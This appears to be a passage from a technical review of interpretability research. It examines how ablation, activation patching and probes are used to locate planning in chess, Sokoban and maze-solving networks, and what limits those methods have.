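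Researchers have good evidence that their test positions require planning, since they used chess puzzles and Sokoban levels that weaker networks had failed. They have paid much less attention to whether the parts they ablated are needed specifically for planning. Jenner and colleagues compared ablations of different heads and squares, and Taufeeque and colleagues compared different channels, but neither group reports the same ablation on positions that need no planning. An experimenter could clear the path channels in levels where each box is one push from its target. If the agent failed these too, the channels would be needed for acting at all, not only for planning.

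### Clearing the memory of the path channels

Taufeeque and colleagues' ablation is the most direct test of whether a set of components supports planning. They erased only what each channel had carried over from earlier time steps, so the channel could still respond to the board and to the other channels. They tested the agent on medium-difficulty levels.

| Channels cleared | Number | Drop in solve rate | Drop divided by number of channels |
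|---|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% | 0.98 |
| Random path channels | 37 | 41.3% | 1.12 |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% | 0.28 |

Clearing 37 path channels reduces performance about four times as much as clearing 37 other channels. The margins of error on the drops are two to three percentage points.

The path channels seem to overlap only partly in what they do. Clearing 37 of the 59 at random does 72% as much damage as clearing all of them. The damage would be small if the remaining 22 could fully replace the cleared ones, and as large as clearing all 59 if every channel were indispensable. Partial overlap fits the channels' roles, since the agent has three to six box channels for each direction, and these differ in how far ahead they store pushes and in which layer they belong to.

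Without the memory of all 59 path channels, the agent's solve rate on medium levels falls from about 77% to either 32% or 19%, depending on whether the reported 57.6% drop is relative or in percentage points. Some of the levels it still solves may need only short plans. The agent also runs nine layers of computation in every time step, which may be enough to rebuild part of a route from the board. Bush and colleagues found a readable plan in a network that keeps no memory between time steps, so planning doesn't strictly require storage. The ablation therefore shows that the agent relies on these channels to keep a plan from one time step to the next, but it doesn't test where the agent works the plan out.

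This kind of ablation can greatly understate a channel's influence. The next-action channels are among the 37 other channels, and by editing them the researchers could control the agent's next move almost every time. Yet clearing the memory of all 37 together lowers performance by only 10.5%, probably because the agent recomputes its next action at every step and has little need for the old value.

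Clearing equal numbers of channels can also disturb the network by different amounts. If path channels hold larger values than the others, clearing them changes the network's activations more, whatever they encode. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) controls for this in a vision network by comparing each ablation with random changes of the same size at the same place, unrelated to what the removed block computed. A similar control for Sokoban would show how much of the 57.6% comes from losing the plan.

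### Damage from abnormal activations

The third premise is hard to satisfy because most interventions create activations that would not occur in normal use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple geometric example. Suppose a network has two activations, and all the normal pairs of values lie within a circle of radius 1 centered at (0, 0). The pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge. If an experimenter combines the first value of (1, 0) with the second value of (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the center and outside the circle.

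In the knight-sacrifice puzzle, patching h4 creates a similar mixture. The activations on h4 come from a board with a piece on h6, while those on the other squares come from a board where h6 is empty. No real position would produce this combination. Jenner and colleagues limited the problem by changing only one piece or pawn, but could not eliminate it.

Grant and colleagues point out that such mixtures are often harmless because the unusual part does not affect later layers. But an abnormal state may activate a pathway that the network never uses in normal operation. The intervention may then produce the behavior the experimenter predicted without showing how the network normally produces it.

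Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how well researchers can detect interventions that work by activating normally silent pathways. They added hidden pathways to four language models, so they knew exactly which interventions worked this way. The pathways stayed silent on all the ordinary test prompts. On a task about pronouns, two common measures of how far an activation is from normal did worse than chance at identifying these interventions, which looked, if anything, more normal than the others.

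The risk was greatest when training was used to find the most effective edit. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of the successful edits found this way worked mainly through the hidden pathways, when those pathways were of the kinds easiest to detect. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on unusual activity in individual units, but in an unmodified Qwen model, about 30% of the successes of one restricted kind of trained edit seemed to depend on such activity.

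These results favor experiments like Jenner and colleagues' patches, which copy activations from real positions, over edits optimized for their effect. But Liu and Chen did not study game-playing networks, and none of their tests reliably detects abnormal combinations of individually normal values. Patching h4 could create such a combination.

Setting a component to zero can be worse than copying a value, because zero may not mean "no information". Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place every ablation of a neuron on a scale:

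λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

The experiment compares two prompts with opposite correct answers. The experimenter sets a neuron's value on one prompt, and λ describes that value relative to the neuron's normal values on both prompts. λ is 1 at the normal value for that prompt, 0 at the midpoint between the two normal values, and −1 at the normal value for the other prompt.

Suppose a neuron has the value 8 when a statement is true and 10 when it is false. On a true statement, m is 9 and Δ is 2, so setting the neuron to zero gives λ = 9. The ablation makes the signal for "true" nine times as strong instead of removing it. On a false statement, the same ablation gives λ = −9, a very strong signal for the wrong answer.

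Zero is a more natural value for the link in L12H12, because the weights that determine how much information one square receives from each of the 64 squares add up to one, so most of them must be small. For the Sokoban agent, Taufeeque and colleagues' choice of method greatly affected the results. In a separate experiment, they set the agent's whole memory output to its average value at the start of each time step, and the agent solved no levels. This result is weak evidence about planning, because the agent may have lost every other ability too.

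### Why a small effect does not show that a part is unused

If two components can do the same job, removing either may have no effect. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe a well-studied case in the language model GPT-2 small. The model reads "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads help produce the right name. Removing all three lowers the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one from 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

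McGrath and colleagues reported this kind of compensation between layers in 2023 and called it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating parts were already active before the removal, rather than reacting to the damage as the name suggests. Suppose one component adds 5 to the score of the right answer, and a later component responds by subtracting 2. Removing the first component also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by only 3.

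To test whether backups switch on only after a failure, Ahmad and colleagues weakened a true-or-false signal in four language models by controlled amounts. If so, the backups' contributions should have stayed constant until the signal fell below some level. Instead, they changed roughly in proportion to the signal. Of 81 later components that the signal could reach, 52 opposed it in this way and 16 reinforced it. An earlier study by Rushing and Nanda had concluded that the process was noisy and probably had no single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues' explanation is simpler, but its main evidence comes from a single task.

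If other parts of Leela compensate when a component is removed, that component would look less important than it is. For example, L13H3 partly does the same job as L12H12. The last layers can also override a move that an earlier mechanism supports, so removing that mechanism may not change the final choice.

Gong and colleagues propose a way to find backups. They first remove a set S of components known to matter, then measure how much more each other component u matters than before:

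growth(u) = effect of removing u after S is gone − effect of removing u from the intact network

In GPT-2 small, this method ranked a known backup head above an unrelated head 94% of the time, versus 67% for the best method that examined only the intact network. The researchers also prove that measuring each part of the intact network can fail to distinguish an inactive backup from an irrelevant component. Jenner and colleagues found L12H12 by patching one head at a time, which cannot reveal such a backup. Repeating the search with the L12H12 link already cut might explain why the link matters so little in most puzzles.

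The maze policy also seems to have more than one representation of its goal, since real cheese attracts it more strongly than edits to the eleven cheese-tracking channels do. Mini and colleagues found that editing several of these channels redirects the policy better than editing one, even if the single-channel edit is larger. They describe the goal representations as redundant and distributed. Removing one cheese channel might therefore change the policy's behavior very little, even if that channel normally contributes to its choices.

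### Why a large effect does not show that a part does the planning

A component can be essential because it carries information that another component computed. The Sokoban agent's next-action channels control its moves almost completely, but they only receive the result of the plan. L12H12 is an attention head, so it too mainly moves information, in this case between squares, and removing it doesn't show how the network produced that information.

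To show that a component does part of the planning, researchers need to explain how it turns its inputs into a better plan. The best example is the set of kernels that extend and erase routes in the Sokoban agent, because Taufeeque and colleagues read the rule from the weights and supported it with edits. This is stronger evidence that the kernels do some of the planning than the 57.6% drop is that the channels do. The agent applies the same kernels on every square, so the rule is stored in specific weights, but the calculation is spread over the whole board.

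Probes can also make it hard to tell which components matter. Suppose channel A controls a box's direction, while channel B usually has the same value but has no influence on the agent's moves. A probe trained to predict the direction may give both channels equal weight, because they predict it about equally well. If an experimenter then uses the probe to raise the total of the two channels by 2 with the smallest possible change, each channel rises by 1. Only the change to A can affect the agent, so the edit is half as strong as it seems. If B is less noisy than A, the probe may give B more weight.

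Taufeeque and colleagues think this is why the earlier probes steered the agent less well than direct edits to the channels. But they also labeled the channels by what their activity predicts, so some of the labels could have the same problem. Their edits show that the box and agent channels influence behavior, but they report no such edits for the 29 channels that combine several directions, almost half of the path channels. They report the ablation for only one trained network, although they found similar channels in four others.

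### A chess network that relies on deeper layers at higher skill

A component's importance can also depend on what the network is being used to do. Maia-3, which predicts human chess moves, takes a player's rating as an input, so the same network can imitate a beginner or a strong player without any change to its weights. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) varied this rating to test whether the same attention heads remain important as skill increases.

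Litman used a version with 23 million parameters and eight layers of 16 attention heads. At each rating from 700 to 2500, in steps of 100, Litman removed each of the 128 heads in turn and measured how much the score of a chosen move changed. The average depth of these effects is

C = Σ ℓ · M_ℓ / Σ M_ℓ

where ℓ is the layer number, from 0 to 7, and M_ℓ is the total size of the changes from removing the heads in that layer one at a time.

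The main test used forks from human games that attack the king and queen at once, with 500 positions for each of four kinds of piece. The table covers the positions where the fork was the network's top choice at every rating.

| Piece giving the fork | Positions | Increase in average depth from 700 to 2500 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 261 | 0.52 layers |
| Bishop | 243 | 0.55 layers |
| Knight | 368 | 0.88 layers |
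| Rook | 238 | 0.52 layers |

The average depth increased at each of the 18 steps for all four pieces. The increase was fastest at low ratings, and for knight forks, 63% of it had happened by a rating of 1200. Litman got a similar result without ablation by decoding the moves from intermediate layers. At higher ratings, the fork's score reached three-quarters of its final value later in the network.

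The average depth can increase even if the shallow layers contribute as much as before. If heads in layers 2 and 6 have equal effects, the average is 4. If only the deeper head's effect then doubles, the average rises to 4.67. Something like this seems to happen in Maia-3. The effect of head L2H8 stays roughly constant as the rating rises. For knight forks, the effects of L5H2 and L7H12 grow four- to eightfold, until these two heads account for 30% of the total. A list of the heads that matter for knight forks would therefore look quite different at a rating of 700 than at 2500.

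Greater dependence on deeper layers at higher ratings does not show that those layers look further ahead, although Litman notes that human players do plan further ahead as they gain expertise. Layers are steps of computation, not moves in the game, and a fork is visible as soon as the piece lands. Quiet moves also came to depend on deeper layers, as did blunders, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, even though the network gave the blunders less probability at higher ratings.

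Chess puzzles give more direct evidence against this interpretation. If deeper layers specialized in look-ahead, they should matter more for longer mates, and probably for sacrifices too. For each puzzle, Litman compared the shift for the solution with the shift for the network's best other move. The solution's extra shift was 0.15 layers for a mate in one, 0.10 for a mate in two and 0.12 for a mate in three, with overlapping margins of error. For sacrifices it was 0.01, indistinguishable from zero. The study better supports the claim that the network uses more specialized tactical heads at higher ratings.

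The study has other limits. Removing heads one at a time can miss cases where other components compensate for the removed head, and Litman did not ablate the MLPs. The code that identified the forks is imperfect. Litman infers what individual heads do mainly from their attention weights. He reports that initial results for a smaller and a larger version of Maia-3 agree with the main finding.

### How much researchers have located in each network

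In all three networks, researchers have found stored information more reliably than they have found the process that produces it. They have traced that process furthest in the Sokoban agent, where they can follow how a single box's route grows.

| Network | What researchers located | Main interventions | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela | Information about the third move, on its target square; one link in L12H12 and 78 piece-movement heads that affect the choice of the first move | Patching single squares; setting attention weights to zero | Which components work out the line, and how the information travels when L12H12 has little effect |
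| Sokoban agent | Future pushes and steps, on the squares where they will happen, in 59 of 96 memory channels; kernels that extend routes and choose between them | Clearing the channels' memory; editing channels and kernels | How the agent decides which box to move next, and how it solves levels without the stored plan |
| Maze policy | The position of the cheese, in 11 of 128 channels halfway through the network | Replacing the channels' activations with those from another maze; editing single activations | Where else the network records the cheese, how it weighs the cheese against the corner, and how it finds a route |
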